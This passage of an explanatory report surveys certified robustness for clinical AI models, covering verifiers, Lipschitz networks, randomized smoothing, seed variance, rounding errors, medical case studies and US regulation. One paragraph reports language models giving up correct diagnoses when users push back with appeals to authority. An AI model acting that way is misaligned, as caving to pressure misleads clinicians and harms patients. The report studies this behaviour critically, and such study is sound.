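The lines rarely fit this well in a large network, so the program adjusts their slopes step by step to make the bounds as tight as possible. If the bounds are still too loose, it picks a unit, treats its "on" and "off" cases separately and computes new bounds for each. It also adds inequalities that tighten the bounds. For some smaller networks, it solves an exact optimisation problem, much as Liu and colleagues did to check monotonicity. It runs on a graphics processor for speed.

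Certification is difficult because there can be so many cases. If 30 units can each be on or off, there are more than a billion combinations. The program can usually rule out large groups of them together, but this isn't guaranteed to work, because certifying a ReLU network is in the class of hard problems that Wurm describes.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare programs from eleven teams, up from eight the previous year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN came first. Of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, it proved the required property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182, leaving 6% unsolved. A deliberately simple entry, which uses straight-line bounds but never divides a problem into cases, proved the property in only 544, partly because it took part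 in fewer of the tests.

The participants chose the problems, and the networks are mostly small, so these figures don't mean that α,β-CROWN could certify 94% of the images a hospital produces. The networks for CIFAR-100 (32-by-32-pixel photographs) and Tiny-ImageNet (64-by-64-pixel photographs) have 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. The vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have fewer than 80,000 because their designers shrank them to make verification possible. The competition also includes a network with 138 million weights, but only 18 problems use it, and the easiest of these let just one pixel change.

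### Lipschitz networks

Another approach is to design the network so that its certificate is easy to compute. A model's *Lipschitz constant* is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the score is 0.5 above the threshold and the constant is at most K, no change smaller than 0.5 / K can flip the answer. For a linear score, the constant is the length of the weight vector, so this is the same calculation as before. With more than two classes, comparing the winning class with each of the others gives a set of radii, and the smallest is the certified radius.

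Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper limit on K, but for an ordinary network this limit is usually far too high. If each of 20 layers can at most double a difference, the product is about a million, and a margin of 0.5 certifies a radius of half a millionth. The true K may be much lower, because a difference that one layer doubles may shrink in the next.

Designers avoid this problem by using only layers that can never increase a difference. The largest networks of this type so far come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. Their network divides an image into positions, describes each position with a list of numbers, and repeats the following steps:

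1. It multiplies each list by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the list without changing its distance from any other list.
2. It moves some of the numbers to neighbouring positions, so that information from different parts of the image can combine.
3. It reverses the first rotation, applies another one and adds a constant to each number.
4. It takes the absolute value of some of the numbers, which can bring two lists closer together but never move them further apart.

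No step can increase the distance between two images, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Certifying an answer then takes one run of the network and a little arithmetic.

The drawback is that the network can't use most of the operations that make ordinary image networks accurate. An ordinary network scans an image with small filters, for example to detect edges. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel filter that preserves all distances can only shift the image, with or without reversing the sign of its values. They make up for some of the lost flexibility by using larger networks, with up to 2 billion weights.

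Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training is also difficult. Hu and colleagues use a fast approximation that introduces small errors, so after each pass through the training data they replace every matrix with the nearest one that is exactly orthogonal.

### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* works with any model, including one whose weights the vendor keeps secret, because it needs only the model's answers. The procedure for a CT scan would be as follows:

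1. Make many copies of the scan and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Report the answer that the model gives most often.

If the model gives the winning answer for a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, the certified radius is

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

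This formula assumes the worst case, in which all the other votes go to a single class. If the second most common class gets 4% of the votes, the full formula, (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.04)), gives a larger radius of about 0.76.

The certificate is possible because the noisy copies of two similar scans overlap heavily, so a small shift in the original scan can't change the vote much. Cohen and colleagues prove that the winner's share falls fastest when the model's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift, as it can be for a linear model. In that case, a shift of size *d* reduces the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. In the example, a shift of 0.3 reduces it from 90% to about 75%, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where the vote is tied. For any other model, the share falls no further, so the radius holds however complicated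 the model is.

Nobody can run the model on every possible noisy copy, so the true value of p is unknown. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to guess the winner, then 100,000 more to calculate a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If 90% of the copies vote for the winner, the radius that can be certified is about 0.55 with 1,000 copies and about 0.63 with 100,000. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only about four times σ.

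Smoothing therefore gives a weaker guarantee than bound propagation and Lipschitz networks, which provide proofs, apart from the rounding errors discussed below. A smoothing certificate is a statistical claim, and in the work of Cohen and colleagues it had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. For most hospitals, that risk would be trivial beside the model's ordinary errors. The certificate also applies to the smoothed predictor, as *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) emphasises. This matters more in practice, because if a hospital saves time by running the original model once on the unaltered scan, the certificate doesn't cover the answer it gets.

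Sometimes the vote is too close and the system abstains. When Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies of each photograph, the system abstained on 12% of the photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker could also make the system abstain often by altering images so that the vote is nearly tied.

### Computing time

A certificate covers only one input, so a hospital that wants the guarantee for every patient has to compute a new certificate for each scan. Even if someone tampered with a scan before its certificate was computed, the model would have produced the same output on the original, as long as the tampering was smaller than the certified radius.

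Computing a certificate adds negligible time for a linear score or a Lipschitz network, but an unpredictable amount with α,β-CROWN. One team trained six networks specially for certification and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 images. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them.

Smoothing takes a more predictable amount of time, but it is slow. In 2019, certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds. More recent work uses far fewer copies. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses 2,000 runs per image as its standard, which is still 2,000 times the work of an ordinary prediction.

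A proposed substitute needs less computation because it approves or rejects an answer after a single noisy run. Its threshold is set with a method related to conformal prediction, so that on average no more than 5% of future inputs are both altered enough to change the answer and approved anyway. This reduces the total from 2,000 runs to 51, with 50 for the vote and one for the approval. The substitute approves 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full certificate. As with conformal prediction, the 5% limit holds only on average, so an approval doesn't certify any particular patient's answer.

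*RRISE* (2026) trains a second model to estimate the radius in one run and reports nearly the same certified accuracy as the full procedure. A hospital relying on this estimate would need to know how often it is too high.

### Accuracy

The table gives recent results on standard sets of photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, CIFAR-100 has 100 and Tiny-ImageNet has 200. "Per value" means that every colour value can change by up to that amount, on a scale from 0 to 1. "In total" refers to the combined change, the measure used first in the linear example.

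| Photographs | Permitted change | Method | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | α,β-CROWN | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | α,β-CROWN | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 per value | α,β-CROWN | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 in total | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 in total | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
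| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 in total | LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 in total | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 in total | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 in total | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The rows for the two methods aren't comparable, because the methods permit different kinds of change to the image. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 and over 80% of ImageNet correctly, so designing or training a network for certification lowers its accuracy even on unaltered images. The loss grows with the radius. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained one network for the small radius and another for the large one, and the second was 16 points less accurate on unaltered images.

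Even the larger of these radii is small. A total change of 1 could turn a single colour value from black to full brightness, or change 1,000 values by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet photograph, it is about two-thirds of a step per value, or less than a tenth of a step for the smaller radius of 36/255. No one could see such a change, and it is far smaller than the difference between two scans of the same patient.

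Smoothing has higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt, the model from Hu and colleagues, at similar radii. On ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues report 56.1% for smoothing at a radius of 0.14, while LipNeXt has 41.2% at 36/255, which is almost the same radius. At a radius of 1, smoothing had already reached 37% in 2019 on a sample of 500 photographs, while LipNeXt now has 22.4%. LipNeXt's advantage is that it gives a proof from one run, while smoothing needs thousands of runs to give a statistical guarantee.

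Larger networks help only slightly. Doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion weights raised its certified accuracy on ImageNet by about one percentage point at either radius. On the smaller CIFAR-10 set, a larger version was more accurate on unaltered photographs but had lower certified accuracy at the largest radius, until Hu and colleagues added artificially generated images to the training data. The CIFAR results in the table depend on this extra data.

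Certified accuracy can understate a network's robustness, because images on which the verifier runs out of time don't count as certified. Two CIFAR-10 networks in the competition report differ only in width. The wider one is more accurate (85.4% compared with 83.5%) but has a lower certified accuracy (60.3% compared with 66.0%). However, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. If all the unfinished cases were robust, the wider network would be robust on more images (74.6% compared with 72.6%). The narrower network is easier to certify, but nobody knows which of the two is more robust.

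### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Training a neural network involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the training examples arrive in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested how much the seed affects certified robustness. They trained ten small networks that differed only in their seed to recognise handwritten digits, and stopped training each one when its accuracy reached 99.4%. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to certify each network on the same 100 images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

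The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. When every pixel could change by 0.007, the program certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The gap between the best and worst networks was as large as 83 points. Someone choosing among these networks by accuracy could not have told which ones were easy to certify.

In a second experiment, the networks classified photographs of the surface of Mars as showing frost or not. The standard deviation of certified robustness was smaller, between 4.9 and 11.8 points depending on the permitted change, but still far larger than the 0.198 points for accuracy.

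The standard deviation of 28.9 points makes the variation between networks look larger than it is. On the digits, average certified robustness fell from 81.6% to 22.3% as the permitted change rose from 0.006 to 0.008, or about 30 points for each extra 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points could therefore arise if the networks' typical radii differed by only about 0.001, or one-seventh of 0.007. Le and Cao also counted an image as uncertified if the program ran out of time, so some of the variation may come from differences in how hard the networks are to verify.

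Le and Cao compare their results with the improvements claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which included a confidence interval. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, well below the 28.9 for digits. The eleven include *LipNeXt*, with its gain of 8 points on ImageNet. This comparison is a good reason to ask researchers for results from several seeds, but it doesn't show that the published gains were luck. Le and Cao used ordinary training, while most networks in such papers are trained or designed for certification, which may make their results vary less. LipNeXt, for example, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 whatever the seed, so only its margins can vary.

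An existing certificate remains valid for its network and image. But the seed matters when a vendor retrains its model, because the new version's certified accuracy may differ from the old one's even if the ordinary accuracy is identical.

A vendor could also train ten networks and sell the one with the best certified accuracy. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune on the test data. To see whether the same networks would do well on different images, they split the 100 images in half. For the digits, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. For the Mars photographs, the correlation was as low as 0.31, although with only 50 images in each half, chance would weaken it even if some networks really were better. A vendor would do better to choose the network on one set of images and report its certified accuracy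 on another.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

The proofs above assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. A neural network adds up thousands of numbers, and different processors may add them in different orders. Even if a proof shows that a score stays slightly above zero, the score a hospital's computer calculates could fall below zero.

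This has happened in experiments. Le and Cao report that Jia and Rinard developed an efficient way to find inputs that break a supposedly proven guarantee. They also cite a benchmark by Manino and colleagues that targets rounding errors, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong. In the 2025 competition, the same verification gave different results on different hardware.

Rounding also makes it hard to decide which of two disagreeing verifiers is right. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample even if it broke the rules by a tiny amount, so one program could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 the organisers required every altered input to stay strictly within the permitted range and ran the network themselves to check its output. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result can still depend on the software and processor when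 an input is very close to the boundary.

Developers can reduce the risk by requiring a safety margin. If rounding could change a score by at most 0.0001, they could certify that the score stays above 0.001 instead of above zero. They can also use a verifier that allows for rounding in its own calculations, as PyRAT, one of the competition entries, does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Neither precaution adds much computation compared with the search.

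Verifiers can also contain programming mistakes. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the program in fourth place gave 94. To catch such mistakes, the organisers include problems whose answers they know in advance, some with counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find. They eventually want to require every verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. A hospital or regulator could then rely on a certificate without trusting the company that produced it or the verifier the company used.

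## What robustness certificates deliver for clinical models

Researchers have certified models that outline organs on X-rays, classify heartbeats and detect seizures. On images, the certificates mostly cover changes too small for a person to see. Much of what goes wrong in hospitals involves larger or different kinds of changes, such as a blurred scan or a new group of patients, which these certificates don't cover.

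### Outlining organs on chest X-rays

A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, for example as lung or not lung. Researchers compare the region it marks with an expert's using the *Dice score*, which is twice the number of pixels the two regions share, divided by the sum of the two regions' pixel counts. If the model and the expert each mark 1,000 pixels as collarbone and agree on 780 of them, the score is 2 × 780 / 2,000, or 0.78.

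Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, applied randomized smoothing to five public datasets of chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopies. They call it the first attempt to certify medical segmentation models, which they note regulators were already approving. The method makes 100 noisy copies of each image and cleans them with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images. The segmentation model then labels every pixel in each copy, and each label counts as one vote for that pixel. The system certifies a pixel's label if there is strong enough evidence that it would win at least 75% of the votes across all possible noisy copies, and otherwise abstains.

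The 75% requirement fixes the certified radius at 0.674 times the standard deviation of the noise. The table gives the Dice scores for the best of three network designs on one set of chest X-rays.

| Certified radius | Lungs | Heart | Collarbones | Pixels without a certified label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No certificate, unaltered images | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0% |
| 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5% |
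| 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 8% |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12% |

The results for lungs and hearts are good, but the collarbones are almost lost at the largest radius. Laousy and colleagues attribute this to the collarbones' small size, and add that cleaning the image may remove fine detail. This is a serious weakness for radiology, because nodules and hairline fractures are also small. Larger structures did better on other kinds of image too. For skin lesions, the score fell only from 0.85 to 0.77 as the radius grew.

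The study's Dice scores overstate performance because they exclude pixels on which the system abstained, which are often near the edges of a structure, where outlining is hardest. The test set was also small, with about 50 of the dataset's 247 X-rays.

An advantage of the method is that it doesn't require retraining the segmentation model. An earlier method required training on noisy images, which lowered the model's lung score on unaltered X-rays from 0.97 to 0.91. At the largest radius, that model's certified lung score was close to zero, but it had been trained with only the smallest amount of noise, so the comparison is harsh.

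### Guarantees for a whole outline

Segmentation needs a guarantee for hundreds of thousands of pixels at once. If each pixel in a 512-by-512 image had a certificate with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 262 certificates could be wrong. Laousy and colleagues use a statistical correction that makes the requirement for each pixel stricter, which is one reason their system abstains.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) analyze the whole output together in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*. They say that segmentation models are too large for exact verifiers such as α,β-CROWN. Their method runs the model on many randomly altered versions of an image, builds a region around the outputs, and widens the region using conformal prediction. It then classifies each pixel as robust, non-robust or unknown. They tested it on data including lung images and retinal scans,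 and report much less conservative bounds than earlier methods.

The guarantee combines a coverage rate with a confidence level. Suppose a hospital tries 1,000 random alterations, measures how far each output falls from what the method predicted, and sets its limit at the second-largest distance. It can then be 99.95% confident that at least 99% of further alterations from the same random source will stay within the limit. This is useful for random disturbances, but an attacker would deliberately look for an alteration in the remaining 1%.

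### How small the certified changes are

The largest radius in the X-ray study, 0.67, limits the overall size of a change. For a single-channel image of 512 by 512 pixels with values from 0 to 1, an equal change to every pixel could be at most

0.67 / √(512 × 512) = 0.67 / 512 = 0.0013

On the usual scale of 0 to 255, this is a third of one grey level. An image stored in whole grey levels can't record a change that small in each pixel, but it can record a change of one level in 11% of the pixels, which has the same overall size. An attacker could also concentrate the change on about 45 pixels, altering each by a tenth of the full range. The next table compares the radius with some larger changes to the same image.

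| Change to a 512-by-512 image | Overall size | Multiple of the 0.67 radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level | 2.0 | 3 |
| Every pixel brighter by 1% of the full range | 5.1 | 8 |
| Every pixel altered by four grey levels | 8.0 | 12 |
| Image moved sideways by one pixel, if neighbouring pixels typically differ by five grey levels | 10.0 | 15 |

A radiologist would hardly notice any of these changes. A patient who breathes in more deeply or stands at a slightly different angle changes the image far more. The model may well give the same answer after these larger changes, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

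### Heart traces and seizure recordings

Short signals have fewer inputs than images, so exact proofs of robustness are more practical for them. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) gives some reason to want such proofs, because it describes heart traces that look normal to the eye but mislead a neural network. To show that such examples are common, the researchers sampled 1,000 adversarial versions of one trace by adding a little noise and smoothing the result. They warned about devices that interpret heart signals, such as pacemakers, and called for provable guarantees.

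Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, provided some robustness certificates for clinical models. They trained a separate small network for each of 14 patients with irregular heartbeats and 23 with epilepsy. Each heartbeat network took in 320 measurements, just under a second of signal. Each seizure network took in 2,048 measurements, or four seconds of signal from two pairs of electrodes.

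Verifiers that use bound propagation lose precision at every layer because small overestimates add up. Baninajjar and colleagues reduce this loss by going through the trained network layer by layer and using an optimisation program to set as many weights as possible to zero without changing the network's answers on a validation set. The sparser networks performed about as well as the originals, and the verifier proved robustness for up to 34 times as many heartbeats and up to 24 times as many seizure recordings.

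These multiples may overstate the practical gain. Each patient had 957 heartbeats on average, of which an eighth, about 120, were for testing. If the verifier could prove the original network robust on only one of those 120, a 34-fold improvement would still leave 86 without a proof. Retraining may also change the number considerably, since Le and Cao found large differences between networks that differed only in their random seed. But the study suggests a practical approach for devices that monitor one person, because a small personal network is much easier to verify than one built for everybody.

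### Bounds on a model's confidence

A certificate that guarantees a model's diagnosis won't change under small input changes doesn't necessarily limit how much its stated confidence can change. Such an input change could leave a diagnosis of pneumonia in place but raise its stated probability from 60% to 95%, and a doctor might then start treatment without a further test.

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to limit this. Their method sorts predictions into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and measures how far the average confidence in each bin is from the share of correct answers. It then calculates an upper limit for this error when someone alters the images:

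limit = measured error + √( ln(2/0.05) / 2m ) + L × R

The second term allows for chance and depends on *m*, the number of cases in the bin. In the third term, *L* is the Lipschitz constant, the most the confidence can change per unit of change in the image, and *R* is the radius. Suppose a bin has 100 cases and a measured error of 0.04, *L* is 1.5 and *R* is 0.1. The limit is then 0.04 + 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.33. If the model's average confidence in that bin is 85%, it might be right only 52% of the time.

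Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 image-classification tasks, including blood cells, retinas and breast ultrasound, with four networks, four kinds of attack and random noise. On familiar data, the limit held in 90% to 99% of bins. Simpler methods, which used the error measured on altered images as the limit, succeeded in fewer than half of bins. On three tasks whose test images came from a different source than the training images, the method did worse and its results varied more. With ResNet-18, an older network design, the limit held in only 23% to 57% of bins.

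The limits were also loose, differing from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.59 on average on familiar data. A limit this far above the real error seldom helps a doctor decide whether to believe a stated probability of 85%.

The limits that *CalCErt* calls certified aren't proven. A proof needs *L*, the steepest slope that the confidence reaches anywhere within the radius. The method instead uses the gradient, the slope at the original image. A network's confidence can be almost flat at one image and steep a short distance away, and the method would underestimate *L* in that case. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation and describe the work as exploratory.

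The other terms also have gaps. The formula for chance accounts for the sampling of patients but not for an attack that turns right answers into wrong ones, which is a danger in low-confidence bins. Because some bins held very few cases, the researchers used the same allowance for chance for every bin. The 90% to 99% figure is therefore a test result for particular attacks on particular datasets. It is good for an approximate method, but a hospital shouldn't treat it as a guarantee.

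### Measuring random changes instead

A robustness certificate fails if even one change within the radius would alter the model's answer, however unlikely that change is. *Probabilistic robustness*, a less strict measure, is the share of random changes of a chosen kind to an image after which the model still labels it correctly. If the model labels an image correctly after 999 of 1,000 such changes, the image has a probabilistic robustness of 99.9% but would still fail certification.

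Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that probabilistic robustness is closer to what happens in practice. They tested two common networks on bowel tissue images in nine categories, using disturbances that cameras and staining can cause. The smaller network, ResNet-18, classified 90.68% of the unaltered images correctly, and the larger one was slightly more accurate.

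| Disturbance | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% |
| Poor focus | 66.03% | 72.32% |
| Brightness raised | 62.84% | 67.91% |
| Brightness lowered | 76.83% | 77.03% |
| Colour saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% |

Motion blur more than halved the smaller network's performance. The larger network was more robust to poor focus but no more robust to changes in saturation, so a hospital can't assume that the more accurate model is also the more robust one.

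These figures are sampling estimates for one dataset and two older networks. They also depend on how severe the researchers made each disturbance, and a well-maintained scanner might never blur an image that badly. Still, the test revealed a weakness that a certificate for tiny pixel changes would not have revealed. A hospital can repeat the test cheaply with the amount of blur its own equipment produces.

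### Language models and the meaning of a small change

For text, the first difficulty is defining a small change. *CluCERT* (2025), a general method not designed for medicine, makes many versions of a sentence by masking some words and replacing them with similar ones. The model labels every version, and the method returns the most common label, as with noisy copies of a scan. The certificate covers a limited number of word changes.

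Changing one word in a clinical note can reverse its meaning, as with "denies chest pain" and "reports chest pain." A safe model has to respond to that difference, so a certificate that its answer stays the same would prove a fault. Developers of a medical certificate would therefore have to decide which word replacements preserve the medical meaning, and they can't do that from a list of similar words alone.

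Certificates for general language models also cover little so far. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) reports that ordinary models could be certified for certain tasks, "although to a limited extent". Its certificates allow up to 10% of altered versions to fail. Additional processing to reduce a model's bias increased the share of examples that could be certified.

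Some changes that leave the medical meaning intact still have large effects. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) reports that reversing the order of multiple-choice answers can change the performance of medical models that read images and text by up to 20 percentage points. Extra training on medical data did not fix this sensitivity and sometimes made it worse. A certificate for pixel noise wouldn't protect against reordered answers, because the image stays the same. *PromptSmooth* offers that narrower kind of protection. According to *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), it adjusts the text that accompanies an image so that the model stays accurate when the image is noisy.

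*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) tested another kind of pressure by challenging models' correct diagnoses over several turns of conversation. For GPT-4o, now an old model, one measure of failure rose from 0.162 under ordinary conditions to 0.962 when the challenge appealed to authority. Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 had good medical knowledge and were much more resistant, so the weakness isn't inevitable. But none of the certificates above would apply to a consultant insisting that the diagnosis is wrong, because that is more than a small change to a few words.

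Another kind of certificate compares two models on unaltered inputs. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) examines whether a compressed language model can replace a reference model for decisions such as whether to keep or reject a term extracted from a clinical text. If the two models agree on all 300 sample decisions, a standard formula gives 95% confidence that they disagree on no more than about 1% of similar decisions. The method calculates separate limits for "accept" and "reject" decisions and hands off all decisions in any class it can't certify. The paper states that the method doesn't control whether the reference decision is medically correct, so the compressed model can keep its certificate even if both models miss the same allergy.

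### A stable answer can be wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a similar objection to robustness certificates in general. People often describe the certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but this assumes the model's original answer was right. Certified accuracy accounts for wrong answers on a test set, where researchers know the correct labels, but a hospital doesn't know the correct label for a new patient.

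A hospital also can't use a certificate to tell whether someone has already tampered with the input. The linear score from the previous section put one patient 0.5 above the alarm threshold, with a certified radius of 0.5. If an attacker changes that patient's record by 1.0 in the worst direction, the score falls to 0.5 below the threshold. The altered record also has a certified radius of 0.5, so the certificate doesn't distinguish it from a genuine record. The guarantee works only if the hospital knows that no attacker can make changes larger than the radius.

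Certificates could help an attacker, because anyone who can see the radius learns what size a change must exceed to alter the prediction. A hospital would therefore have to restrict access to them. Attackers can also choose a kind of change that the certificate doesn't measure. A certificate for the overall size of a change gives very little protection against someone who changes every pixel slightly. For the X-ray model, it covers such changes only up to the third of a grey level calculated above. Rotating or shifting the image usually falls outside the guarantee.

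Cullen and colleagues therefore fear "security theater", where a hospital sees the word "certified" and neglects other precautions. They accept that even incomplete protection has value, but think the false reassurance is likely to outweigh it. They offer no experiment to support this prediction about how people would behave. Their mathematical points are much stronger and hold even if the certificate is carefully worded.

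### Deliberate attacks and ordinary failures

Finlayson and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that people in health care have a motive for such attacks because large payments can depend on a diagnosis. If an insurer's software decides whether to pay for an operation, a clinic could alter an image until the software approves the payment.

Experiments leave little doubt that unprotected models are vulnerable. *Secure Diagnostics* (Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on six networks that detect fractures on X-rays, allowing each pixel to change by about four grey levels. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 93.48% to zero. The other five started from networks already trained to resist attacks on everyday photographs, with only the final layer retrained to detect fractures. Their accuracy under attack was between 69.37% and 86.96%,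 and they were also more accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered X-rays.

This is a much larger change than the certified radius of the X-ray segmentation model, and the defence did not reduce accuracy. But its robustness has not been proven, and a stronger attack might succeed more often. A hospital that seriously expects attacks has reason to want certificates if they cover changes of a realistic size.

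A dishonest clinic may not bother with invisible changes to pixels, because it could submit another patient's X-ray or enter a false diagnosis code without knowing anything about neural networks. A robustness certificate wouldn't prevent either fraud. Checking where an image came from would help against both substituted and altered images.

Distribution shift can occur without an attacker. In ultrasound, for example, pressing the probe too hard can lower the image's contrast. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) treat such shifts separately from adversarial attacks, because training a model to resist one doesn't guarantee resistance to the other. They propose a training method that uses both attacked images and ordinary variations such as changes in contrast, and report better results on both problems.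 They also cite a review in which fewer than 6% of 516 studies of AI for medical images tested their models on outside data.

The sepsis model sold by Epic, an electronic records company, is the best-known example of what outside testing can reveal. The model was a fairly simple weighted formula, but Epic did not publish it, so it was a black box to hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Shift may not account for the whole gap in AUROC, because Epic and the study defined sepsis differently.

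A robustness certificate would not have exposed this failure. It would have shown only how much a patient's measurements would have to change to switch the alarm on or off. Many of the missed patients could have had large certified radii, because a score far below the threshold is very stable. The researchers found the problem by comparing the model's alarms with the patients' outcomes.

Epic later released a second version that hospitals can train on their own records. Local training deals with differences between hospitals more directly than a certificate could, but each hospital still has to test the trained model on its own patients.

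### Fragile cases and measurement error

Certificates are more useful when a hospital pays attention to the cases that don't get one. Cullen and colleagues think a missing certificate is the only reliable information a user can currently act on. If a small change could reverse a patient's result, the hospital can repeat the blood test or ask a doctor to look again. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't identify these patients.

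This works only if such cases are fairly rare. On ImageNet, more than a quarter of the LipNeXt network's correct answers had no certificate even at the smaller radius. A radiology department that had to review scans at that rate would spend much of its time checking correct answers. Some cases also lack a certificate because the verifier ran out of time, which isn't evidence about the patient.

Certificates are more useful for laboratory values. Suppose a hospital's analyser can be wrong by up to 0.2 in either direction when it measures lactate, and an alarm sounds above 2.0. If the reading is 2.3, the true value is between 2.1 and 2.5, so it is certainly above the threshold. If the reading is 2.1, the true value could be as low as 1.9, and the hospital should repeat the test. The same reasoning extends to a GAM with twenty inputs, each with its own measurement error. Because the size of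 the permitted change comes from the equipment, the certificate shows whether measurement error could change the result, which a doctor might want to know.

A robustness certificate doesn't cover recording errors. A glucose level of 5.5 mmol/L is 99 mg/dL, and a program that reads the 99 as mmol/L is working with a value 18 times too high. A simple check for implausible values catches this error more easily than a certificate would.

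For images, certificates protect against random sensor noise better than the earlier comparison of sizes suggests. The radius is set by the worst possible direction, while random noise spreads over all 262,144 directions. For a linear score whose weight vector has length 1, noise with a standard deviation of one grey level would typically move the score by only 0.004, so a margin of 0.67 would be more than enough. A smoothed model behaves similarly, because averaging over noisy copies also limits how fast its vote can change in any one direction. This reasoning does not apply to streaks from a metal implant or a badly calibrated detector, which shift many pixels in a consistent pattern.

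Researchers can also try to prove something about the patient instead of the model's output. *Vancomycert* (Sirman et al., 2026) does this for a system that delivers vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high. Sirman et al. explain that neural network verifiers can check only linear relations between a network's inputs and outputs. The drug's level in the blood, however, follows non-linear equations and depends on how quickly the patient absorbs and eliminates it. They therefore combine a verifier with an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

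A proof about drug levels is much closer to what harms patients than one about pixel brightness, but it depends on equations that describe how the patient's body handles the drug. Kidney function, weight and age all affect this. If the kidneys begin to fail during treatment, the drug leaves the body more slowly, and the proof holds only if its assumptions allowed for a patient that ill.

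## What regulators require and what a preference for interpretable models would demand

As of late 2026, none of the main US or EU texts on clinical AI requires an interpretable model or a formal proof of robustness. Regulators ask companies to describe their models, test them and monitor them after sale. Making interpretability the norm would therefore take new rules. Those rules would affect a sepsis score very differently from a model that reads mammograms.

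### US decision-support software that needs no FDA review

US law comes closest to rewarding interpretability through an exemption. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so companies can sell it without going to the FDA. The software must meet four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

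1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
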